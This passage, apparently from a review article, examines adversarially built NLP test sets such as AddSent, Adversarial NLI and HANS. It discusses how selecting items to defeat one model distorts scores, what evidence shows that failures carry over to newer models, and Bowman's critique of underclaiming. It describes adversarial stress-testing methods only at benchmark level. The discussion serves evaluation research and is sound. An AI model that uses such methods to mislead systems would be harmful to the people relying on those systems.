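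XLNet scored slightly higher than BERT but more than 20 points below people. This suggests that XLNet had difficulty with such references even after training on them. It doesn't show how many of BERT's original errors XLNet would have repeated, because XLNet had trained on Quoref and the BERT model used as the adversary had not. Some of the correct answers may also have come from a new shortcut, choosing the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the passage. Such an entity was the answer to 51% of the questions BERT got right, compared with 12% of those it got wrong.

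Gupta and colleagues' best score on Quoref, 64.1, came from a later model trained on SQuAD. In 2019, any model other than the one the questions were written to defeat would probably have scored above zero, so the result should not be described as progress from 0 to 64.1.

### Why an absolute score reveals little about ability

Bowman argued that absolute scores on adversarially collected test sets are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, however capable they are.

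Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, and model A answers 9,500 correctly. A test made from its 500 errors gives A a score of 0%. If $E_A$ is the set of questions A gets wrong and $E_B$ the set that another model B gets wrong, then B's score on this test is

$$1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

Only the errors that B shares with A count against it:

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Errors shared with A | Score on A's errors |
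|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 500 | 0% |
| B | 95% | 400 | 20% |
| C | 90% | 100 | 80% |

Model B is as accurate as A but scores only 20%, because it makes mostly the same errors. Model C makes twice as many errors as either but gets the best score, because 900 of its 1,000 errors are on questions that are not in the test.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that a model can score better on such tests by being different from the adversary, the model the questions were written to defeat, without being better than it. A developer could even avoid the adversary's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also objected that these tests leave out skills the adversary has already mastered, so a newer model that had lost one of those skills would not lose points for it.

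The same selection could make a careful person score zero. Bowman and Dahl asked whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some have argued for yes. Bowman and Dahl cite research that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several natural language inference datasets. Suppose a careful reader disagrees with the majority label on 200 of the 10,000 questions. That reader would score 0% on a test made up of those 200 questions, even if all 200 answers were defensible.

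### Does the target model do worse than its rivals?

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a natural language inference dataset, offers some evidence that questions written to defeat one model can measure another. Writers tried to fool BERT-large in the first of three collection rounds and groups of RoBERTa models in the other two. The researchers then trained BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the training data from all three rounds, along with older datasets. The table gives the models' accuracy on the test sets, where guessing would be right about a third of the time.

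| Model | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa scored 6 points higher than XLNet in the first round, but lower in the two rounds written to defeat RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues inferred that the three models have different weaknesses. The second-round difference was only 18 questions out of 1,000 and could be chance, but the third-round difference was larger.

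These datasets cover too few target models to establish a general pattern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, got around this by using a program in place of human writers. The program, AFLite, removes the easy items from an existing dataset. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes its aim as removing items that contain artifacts, including ones nobody had identified before. In the version that Phang and colleagues used, it works as follows:

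1. Researchers fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every item into a vector.
2. The program trains 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the training vectors, and each classifier predicts the label of every test item.
3. If at least 75% of the predictions for a test item are correct, the program removes it as too easy.
4. The program also removes easy training items and repeats the process until it finds few more to remove.

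Phang and colleagues used each of 18 pretrained models as an adversary to filter four datasets, two for natural language inference and two of multiple-choice questions. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI test data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

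Nearly every model fell in the ranking when its own pretrained version had filtered the questions, and none rose. The rankings also varied widely depending on the model used for filtering. Some of this variation was probably noise, since scores on the hardest sets were close together. But noise alone should have moved some models up, so the consistent falls suggest that a model is at a real disadvantage on questions filtered by its own pretrained version.

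Filtering also left a higher share of questions that people disagree about. In the full MultiNLI test data, 88.5% of individual annotators' labels agreed with the majority, compared with 73.2% in the set left after filtering with the strongest adversary. The disputed questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy does not distinguish between these cases.

In a smaller check by Phang and colleagues on *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa-large scored well below chance in the two rounds written to defeat it, while most other models scored near chance. On the questions from *Beat the AI*, the target models seemed only slightly more disadvantaged than other models, and stronger models still generally did better. Phang and colleagues advised researchers to test many models and not to judge a set's difficulty by the score of the model it was written to defeat.

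### Which comparisons are still useful?

Bowman's argument about absolute scores doesn't rule out comparing models, which he treated as a largely separate issue in his 2021 paper. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he argued that adversarially collected test sets can't measure relative performance either. But he still thought adversarial collection was promising for producing training data, analysing errors and comparing the robustness of a known group of models.

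Researchers can compare models by how often question writers defeat each one. Bowman and Dahl proposed competitions in which people try to defeat several systems and researchers compare how difficult each is to defeat. Because failed attempts also count, no model is guaranteed a score of zero.

Bartolo and colleagues reported the figures for a rough version of this test. The last column estimates how often an attempt produced a usable question that beat the model. It is the success rate multiplied by the share of questions that passed the check with other people.

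| Model attacked | Attempts that beat the model | Questions that people could answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 52% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 36% |

By this measure, BERT lost about a quarter less often than BiDAF, and RoBERTa about 30% less often. This is a much smaller improvement than the scores on the BiDAF set suggest. However, the workers could adapt to each model, and they spent longer on each task against the transformers (about 12 minutes, versus 9 for BiDAF). People could still find weaknesses in BERT and RoBERTa with moderate effort, but these were not necessarily the ones BiDAF had.

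Human checks help with Bowman's other objection, that a test could consist of debatable items. In *Adversarial NLI*, at least two people besides the writer normally had to confirm the label, and an expert later judged only 3 to 4% of a sample to be ambiguous or debatable. *Beat the AI* required only one of three people to give a matching answer. This rule raises the human scores somewhat, because it removes questions that all three people missed.

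Checking the answers makes models less likely to lose points for reasonable answers, but a model whose errors differ from the adversary's still has an advantage. The fairest comparison is therefore between models that differ from the adversary by about the same amount, though researchers have no simple way to measure that difference in advance.

### Scores on Adversarial NLI in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight general-purpose language models on *Adversarial NLI* without fine-tuning them. The table compares four of these with RoBERTa, which was trained on the dataset. RoBERTa's MultiNLI score comes from the base version, and its other score comes from Nie and colleagues' large version.

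| Model | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

Qwen beat RoBERTa by 19 points without any training on the task, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did hardly better than RoBERTa, and two of the eight models did slightly worse. Developers had released stronger models by late 2026, so 77.9 may not be the best achievable score.

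Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, scored higher on *Adversarial NLI* than on MultiNLI. The comparison used only 400 items per task, and Grok may have lost points on MultiNLI by interpreting the labels differently from the annotators. Still, the result suggests that questions collected because RoBERTa failed on them need not be especially hard for a very different model.

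Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed all the nouns from the test items. The models that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29% on Adversarial NLI. The remaining words in the adversarially collected items evidently contain fewer clues to the answer, so a high score on Adversarial NLI is better evidence that a model uses the content of both sentences.

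Memorised test items could also explain high scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public pretraining data and found more than 70% of the premises from the first two rounds, which came from Wikipedia, but at most 4% of the longer hypotheses. They could not search the training data for Qwen, GPT-4o or Grok.

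## What evidence would show that a failure has carried over?

Test scores alone rarely show that a newer model has kept an older one's failure, because the conclusion can depend on the measure researchers choose, the early system they compare it with, how they select the test items, and which training run they test.

### Four ways to measure the same loss

Bowman compared BERT and XLNet with ReasoNet and concluded that error rates had halved. The table shows four measures calculated from the F1 scores he used. It also includes results for humans and the single-model version of Mnemonic Reader, which had the highest AddSent score of the sixteen systems in the 2017 test.

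| | ReasoNet | Mnemonic Reader | BERT (base) | XLNet (base) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.1 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 39.4 | 46.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Points lost | 41.7 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 13.1 |
| Share of score lost | 51% | 41% | 27% | 23% | 14% |
| Remaining error | 60.6 | 53.4 | 36.3 | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| AddSent error ÷ ordinary error | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

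The points lost measure how much the added sentence lowers the model's score, and the share lost is that drop divided by the score without the sentence. The remaining error matters most to a user because it measures how often the model is wrong on such passages for any reason. Dividing the error on misleading passages by the error on ordinary ones shows whether a model has improved more on the misleading passages.

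The first three measures show large progress over ReasoNet, but the ratio shows little. If the baseline is the Mnemonic Reader instead, the ratio got slightly worse, and the reduction in BERT's remaining error falls from 40% to 32%. Someone could therefore use the same scores to argue either that the failure had greatly diminished or that nothing had changed.

The ratio alone is weak evidence for the second claim. People had the same ratio as BERT but lost far fewer points. The ratio also rises easily when a model makes few ordinary errors, because its denominator is then small.

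The comparison is also weak because the scores for BERT and XLNet probably include too many unaltered questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by running more than 90 submitted SQuAD systems under one rule. For AddSent, they kept each question's worst result, as Jia and Liang had done. Their scores for Match-LSTM and the single Mnemonic Reader match the 2017 scores.

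On this common scale, BERT-large lost 30.4 points of exact match under AddSent, almost as many as the Mnemonic Reader (31.2). But BERT-large's remaining error was 43.8%, compared with 60.2% for the Mnemonic Reader and 68.2% for the ReasoNet ensemble. XLNet lost only 18.7 points, and its remaining error was 28.8%. How much progress BERT-large shows depends heavily on the measure, while XLNet's progress is large by every measure except the ratio.

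Exact match and F1 can also fall by very different amounts. On questions about *New York Times* articles, the same XLNet system lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match. It must often have given answers that overlapped with the correct one without matching it exactly, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong sentence.

### Does the model do better than its ordinary score predicts?

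A newer model may do better on misleading passages only because it reads better in general. Miller and colleagues plotted each system's AddOneSent score against its F1 on ordinary questions and fitted a straight line. Each extra point of F1 was associated with about 1.48 extra points on AddOneSent.

A fitted line passes through the averages, which are about 84.5 for ordinary questions and 58.9 for AddOneSent in their published table. The predicted AddOneSent score for a system with ordinary score $x$ is therefore roughly

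$$58.9 + 1.48\,(x - 84.5)$$

| System | Ordinary F1 | Predicted AddOneSent | Actual AddOneSent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 82.6 | 56.1 | 48.0 | −8.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 80.1 | 52.4 | 56.0 | +3.6 |
| Smarnet (2017) | 80.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | +7.6 |
| BERT (large) | 92.7 | 71.0 | 71.1 | +0.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 74.6 | 83.5 | +8.9 |

BERT-large is almost exactly on the line. Added sentences hurt it much less than they hurt most early systems, but about as much as its ordinary score predicts. XLNet did about nine points better than predicted. ReasoNet was unusually fragile for a system with its ordinary score, so comparing newer models with it alone exaggerates their progress.

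These differences are rough. About a quarter of the systems used to fit the line are themselves pretrained transformers, and a line fitted to early systems alone might have a different slope. The trend also can't stay linear all the way to a perfect score. The systems scatter widely around the line, so deviations of a few points are common.

### Old test items and new ones

Researchers can test whether a new model repeats an old one's errors by giving it the items that made the old one fail. They can also use the method that produced those items to make new ones against the new model, which tests whether the method still finds failures.

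Confusing tests built against the model being scored with tests built against another model can create a false appearance of progress. When Jia and Liang searched for nonsense strings that would mislead the single Match-LSTM, its F1 fell to 7.6. The same model scored 48.8 on strings built against the BiDAF ensemble. If the second score had belonged to a newer model, it might have looked like a gain of 41 points. The effect was smaller for AddSent, where Match-LSTM scored 27.3 on the sentences that hurt it most and 32.7 on those that hurt BiDAF most.

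When old items were chosen to defeat one early system, a fair test of a new model also needs a second early system that the items were not chosen to defeat. If the new model scores higher than this second system, the selection of items alone can't explain the difference. The same precaution applies to questions that people wrote to defeat a particular model.

If new adversarial items are created for each model, the search for them must be equally thorough. AddSent chooses from up to five sentences per question, so a newer model tested against only one or two candidates gets an easier test. Someone must also check that the original answer is still correct, because attacks that replace words often change the correct answer, and a reasonable response is then scored as a failure.

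### Similar scores can hide different errors

XLNet scored 63.9% and RoBERTa 64.9% on the stress test with numbers. Aspillaga and colleagues found that XLNet was right on 90% of the pairs labelled "entailment", while RoBERTa was right on 89% of those labelled "neutral". Each model scored below 74% on its other labels. The two models were failing on different items, even though their similar totals suggest a shared weakness in arithmetic.

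To check whether a failure has carried over, researchers need to compare errors item by item and know how much overlap to expect. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, offer a yardstick for that overlap. They fine-tuned the base version of BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the initial weights of its small output layer and the order of the training examples.

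On ordinary development items, any two of these runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Each run got about 16% of the items wrong. If two runs have equal accuracy and disagree on 6.9% of all items, then at most half of those disagreements can be cases where the first is wrong and the second is right. The second run therefore repeats at least

$$\frac{16 - 6.9/2}{16} \approx 78\%$$

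of the first run's errors. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would share only about 16% of their errors by chance. If a newer model of similar accuracy repeats 70% of an older one's errors, it is behaving almost like another run of the older model. If it repeats 20%, their equal scores are mostly a coincidence.

Even an error that every run makes may not be a failure of reading. All 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 items wrong, about a third of each run's errors. In one of these items, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The dataset labels this as entailment, but the premise mentions no report. Other shared errors look like real weaknesses. In one, the dataset labels two sentences as a contradiction, where one divides load time into two kinds and the other says it has three parts.

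Adding a sentence to the passage allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can count how many wrong answers came from that sentence. Jia and Liang counted these for the early systems, but Aspillaga and colleagues did not for BERT and XLNet.

### Why one training run isn't enough

The 100 BERT runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI items, but their scores varied widely on HANS, which tests whether models mistake word overlap for entailment. The table shows three kinds of item for which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

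| Premise and hypothesis | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The BERT model tested in the original HANS study failed on every item with subject and object swapped, but another run of the same fine-tuning procedure might have got most of them right. A researcher would therefore need to report accuracy on these items as a range across runs. On passive sentences, no run got more than 4% right, so a researcher could call that failure a property of BERT fine-tuned in this way.

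The runs that did better on word overlap may have learned a different strategy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models, one that used grammatical features and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. It cites later work in which the two groups fell into separate "basins", which roughly means that gradually changing the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other produces worse models along the way.

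Zhou, Nie and colleagues tested more models and datasets, with ten runs of each. They trained the models on both MultiNLI and an older inference dataset. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (recurrent) | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 21.0 ± 1.0 |
| BERT (base) | 84.7 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 1.5 | 39.0 ± 3.8 |
| XLNet (large) | 89.5 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 1.2 | 62.1 ± 3.6 |
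| RoBERTa (large) | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 75.9 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 5.3 |

ESIM failed consistently on both challenge sets, so a single run was enough to reveal its weakness. The transformers scored higher on average, but their scores varied much more between runs. On the number test, the average scores of XLNet and RoBERTa differ by less than one point, while separate runs of RoBERTa typically differ by several. The one-point difference that Aspillaga and colleagues found between the two models is therefore too small to show that either is better.

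The problem is milder for reading comprehension. BERT-base averaged 63.7 on AddSent (standard deviation 0.6), and XLNet-base averaged 69.2 (standard deviation 1.2). The 5.5-point gap is about four times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How similar test items magnify luck

Zhou and colleagues also explained why challenge sets vary so much. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a training run gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy $A$ is the average over all $N$ items, and its variance between runs has two parts:

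$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first part comes from items that flip between right and wrong independently, and in a large test these flips mostly cancel out. The second part comes from items that flip together. HANS sentences are built from a few templates, so a run that learns to handle one template gets hundreds of similar items right at once.

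For BERT-base on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points. It would have been only 0.10 if the items had varied independently. From these figures we can estimate how many independent items would give the same variation:

$$30{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{1.51}\right)^2 \approx 130$$

For judging how much a score owes to chance in the training run, the 30,000 items in HANS are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. The same calculation reduces AddSent's 3,560 entries to about 1,200, which makes sense because the file contains several versions of each of 1,000 questions.

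Choosing the best saved version of a model by its accuracy on ordinary data doesn't stop runs from differing on challenge sets. During training, accuracy on MultiNLI rose smoothly while accuracy on the number test rose and fell, sometimes sharply between neighbouring saved versions. Zhou and colleagues tried using part of each challenge set to choose the version instead. This raised BERT's average on the number test from 41.1% to 48.2%, but runs still differed, and on the test with an extra clause they differed more than before.

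A difference in test scores between runs does not always reflect a difference in ability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a small paraphrase task. BERT-base's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar test items. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained models. Researchers who report the best of several runs may therefore be reporting a lucky score for BERT-base but a better model for BERT-large.

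### Is the problem in the training data or the model?

A new model can repeat an old failure because both learned from the same data. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) tested for this by training a model further on a few challenge examples and then retesting it on both ordinary and challenge examples.

As with the HANS retraining, a recovery suggests a gap in the original data, and no change suggests a limit of the model. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge set probably conflicts with the original data in some way, which makes the result harder to interpret.

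The experiments used only early models. ESIM regained more than 90% of its lost performance on the tests with an extra clause or negation after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI. Further training hardly helped with misspelled words or padded premises. Giving ESIM access to the letters of each word didn't help with misspellings either.

This suggests that failures caused by the data should persist in any model trained on MultiNLI, including transformers, but those caused by the design of early networks could disappear. The table compares these results with the share of accuracy that Aspillaga and colleagues' models lost on the same tests.

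| Test | ESIM after extra training | Loss, two recurrent networks | Loss, three transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra clause | Recovers | 19–36% | 20–29% |
| Extra negation | Recovers | 27–47% | 33–34% |
| Misspelled word | Hardly changes | 7–31% | 5–8% |
| Padded premise | Hardly changes | 29–35% | 2–3% |

The results fit the pattern, since the two failures that ESIM could quickly unlearn are the ones that persisted in transformers. But there are only four tests, and some of the support is weak. Padding initially lowered ESIM's score by only about 2.5 points, and one of the recurrent networks handled misspellings as well as BERT did.

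The method can also give misleading results. ESIM regained all the accuracy it had lost on the number test after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples and found that three simple rules solve 82% of the number test. For example, 95% of the hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than" are labeled "neutral".

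AddSent has a similar flaw. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF recovered more than 60% of its loss, while its ordinary score dropped by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected that it had learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that this early work gave only limited insight into question answering. A useful version for BERT or XLNet would vary both the fake answers and the position of the added sentence, as Wang and Bansal did, so that the model couldn't rely on either.

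Pretrained models don't always pass such a test cleanly. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021) describes giving RoBERTa-large 100 to 300 altered examples from a task about tables. The model improved on altered examples but got worse on the original ones. A strong model should have handled both, so the extra examples apparently replaced one habit with another.

### Human scores and familiar test items

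A model's score can fall on a new test because the test is harder for everyone. Human scores help distinguish this from a weakness in the model, but only if the people know the task. Some members of Miller's team took the test after practising on 500 training questions and comparing their answers with the reference answers. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, which matched XLNet's score and was well above that of the original crowdworkers.

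People then answered questions of the same kind about Amazon product reviews, and their score fell by 3.0 points. BERT-large lost 11.9 points, XLNet 13.4 and a version of BiDAF 21.0. The reviews were slightly harder to read, but this explains only a small part of the models' losses. All three models were far less robust than people to a change that was not designed to mislead them.

The opposite problem is a test that has become too easy for a particular model because it has seen the answers. AddSent and AddOneSent use questions from SQuAD's development set, which anyone can download. Miller and colleagues learned that three submitted systems had trained on that set. Two XLNet submissions, one of them from this group, show how much this may matter:

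| System | SQuAD test set (F1) | AddSent (exact match) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 63.7 | 78.4 |
| XLNET-123++, trained on the development set | 94.9 | 73.3 | 84.5 |

The two submissions perform equally well on SQuAD's private test set, but the one that had seen the development questions looks much more resistant to added sentences. It could have remembered many of the answers, which would make an added sentence less likely to mislead it. The submissions may also differ in other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap.

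Miller and colleagues wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles, and systems ranked in almost the same order as on the original SQuAD test, with only slightly lower scores. Years of competition on the same test had not made SQuAD scores misleading, but training directly on the test questions could. Later language models learn from huge amounts of web text that may include SQuAD, so a high AddSent score is convincing only if the model also does well on new passages and questions.

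If a model saw the test answers in training, an old failure can seem to disappear, but this can't easily make a failure seem to persist. Wrong labels can, because a model that reads correctly will still be marked wrong on them.

### A protocol, applied to a claim about negation

A researcher who wants to show that a failure has carried over should:

1. Name the models, the test and the measure, and give the raw scores on ordinary and altered items.
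2. Compare the new model with several early systems and with what its ordinary score predicts.
3. Use the old items as well as new ones made by the same method, and check the correct answers.
4. Compare the errors item by item, using two runs of one model as a yardstick.
5. Train every model several times and report the spread.
6. Add a few challenge examples to the training data to see whether the failure disappears.
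7. Test people on the same items, and test the model on material it is unlikely to have seen.

Aspillaga and colleagues claimed that transformers are "fragile to adversarial attacks that include strong negation words". Their test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues' ten runs provide better data for checking the claim. The table uses their results for ordinary items, items with the neutral clause "and true is true", and items with the negation.

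| Model | Ordinary | Neutral clause | Negation | Share lost with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.0 | 58.0 | 51.6 ± 1.1 | 33% |
| BERT (large) | 86.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 ± 1.6 | 28% |
| XLNet (large) | 89.3 | 67.5 | 60.5 ± 3.3 | 32% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 90.0 | 63.1 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 33% |

The transformers lost about the same share of their accuracy as ESIM, and the losses are far too large to come from one unlucky run. Their remaining error was lower, at 38 to 40% compared with ESIM's 48%. Every model received the same added words, so nobody had selected the items to defeat an early system. But this also means the test covers only one odd phrase.

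The ten runs also confirm that the negation itself causes only a small part of the loss. Replacing the neutral clause with the negation lowered accuracy by another 2 to 7 points in both ESIM and the transformers.

ESIM recovered quickly after 100 examples, which suggests a gap in MultiNLI, the dataset all of these models learned from. Nobody in these studies tried the same remedy on BERT, XLNet or RoBERTa. The studies also don't compare the models' errors, because neither group of researchers reported which labels ESIM confused.

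The evidence supports the claim that models trained on MultiNLI, with or without pretraining, lose around 30% of their accuracy when this irrelevant clause follows the hypothesis. This is narrower than the published claim. To show that BERT inherited ESIM's failure, researchers would still have to find that the two models give the same wrong labels on the same pairs.

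## What does an old failure tell us about a new system?

Most people who repeat a claim about what language models can't do cite a published failure without running tests themselves, and the failure often comes from a model that developers have since replaced. In *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, Bowman (2021) argued that this habit gives a false picture of the best systems. He published the final version in May 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He used *underclaiming* to mean making claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. Researchers often do this to other people's systems rather than their own.

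### Citing a 2017 result as a fact about current systems

Bowman's main example is Jia and Liang's test with added sentences. None of the systems they tested used a pretrained network, but later papers often cited the result without saying so. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, for example, cited it to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, when test cases come from a different distribution than the training data. Bowman objected to the word "current" and to the implication that such failures are a basic feature of neural language models. He found similar statements in other highly cited papers from the previous two years.

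A claim can be true even if the citation doesn't support it. Linzen had co-written the HANS study, which found that BERT, unlike people, nearly always mistook word overlap for entailment. That study was direct evidence about a pretrained transformer, whereas Jia and Liang had tested only earlier systems.

Bowman also criticised papers that used scores on *Adversarial NLI* to claim that language models ignore negation. These papers didn't mention that people had written the test items to defeat a particular model. Other papers misused Bender and Koller's (2020) argument that a system trained only on the form of text can't, in principle, learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world, but the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks that involve only text. One paper cited it to justify a new training technique, although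 models trained that way would still learn from text alone.

### How far research lags behind the models

To see how old the models in new research were, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. A similar check of a conference in late 2021 gave a median of two years.

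He acknowledged that careful analysis takes time, and that an older model lets researchers check whether they can reproduce a known effect. But someone reviewing the literature will then compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of older ones. The difference in performance can be large. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a commonsense test in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%. DeBERTa is so similar to BERT that researchers can usually run the same analysis on both.

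In an interview with Potts (2023, *Podcast episode*), Bowman, who helped build GLUE, a set of nine language tests, recalled that the first papers to use it, including the BERT paper, left out its Winograd questions as impossible. Better-trained versions of much the same systems were soon solving them.

The lag persists. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. The average time between the release of the newest model named in a paper and the paper's publication rose from about four months to eighteen. Researchers did move to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. If they had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

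Randomised trials, usually the most trusted evidence in medicine, had a median lag of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attributed this to the choice of models rather than the length of the trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and that the other trials were no further behind than other kinds of study. This is weak evidence against trial length as a cause, because the longer a trial takes, the more likely the developer is to stop updating the model family before it ends. They also seem to have dated each family by its latest release, so a trial that used an old version of a family still in development would look up to date.

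Another way to measure the lag is by ability. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{score of the best model available} - \text{score of the best model tested}$$

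at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. Most papers didn't report when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. With other assumptions, the median ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

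Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. They had decided in advance not to single out a real paper as a bad example, so they described an imaginary one. In it, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without tools or web search, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news story reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor in 2026 takes this as a fact about current systems. Each step is plausible, but the reader never learns which model failed. Potts described a real habit of this kind in 2023, when he said he winced at people citing a 2017 paper to show that models can't handle negation.

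### Fighting hype or making a baseline look weak?

Bowman attributed underclaiming largely to researchers' efforts to counter hype. In the interview with Potts, he said he had occasionally heard colleagues openly defend underclaiming. They regarded overstating a system's ability as deeply irresponsible but understating it as excusable or even desirable.

Some readers who commented on his draft online thought ordinary incentives were a better explanation. A new method looks more impressive if the existing ones look bad, and more useful if the problem it addresses is still unsolved. Researchers also copy citations without checking whether they still apply. One of the papers that Bowman criticised cited Jia and Liang's result and then presented a fix for the problem. A commenter pointed out that someone trying to dampen hype would be unlikely to announce a solution.

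Bowman partly agreed. An earlier draft had discussed such motives, but he chose a kinder explanation to avoid alienating the researchers he was criticising. He admitted that this explanation was sometimes too kind to be plausible. He also noted that a growing share of researchers analyse models rather than build them, and so have less reason to make a baseline look weak.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested a related suspicion, that researchers choose old models to get negative results. If researchers did this, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. But the test looked only at which models researchers study, so it doesn't show whether the commenters were right about citations.

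### What to report about a failure

Whatever the motive, Bowman proposed the same remedy. Anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current systems in that area;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

A report following this rule might describe the 2017 result this way: "Jia and Liang found that sixteen early systems, all trained without a pretrained network and much weaker than today's best, lost about half their score when a sentence written to mislead such systems was added." This is hardly longer than the usual citation, and no reader would mistake it for a finding about BERT.

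Bowman deliberately applied the rule only to failures, although he thought a similar rule for successes could help. When a new model comes out, researchers are likely to check whether it can still do what the previous one did well, but much less likely to check whether it still fails where the previous one failed. Outdated claims of failure are therefore less likely to be corrected than outdated claims of success.

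*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) fits the second half of this argument. It examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor when the study was published. Only three studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in general.

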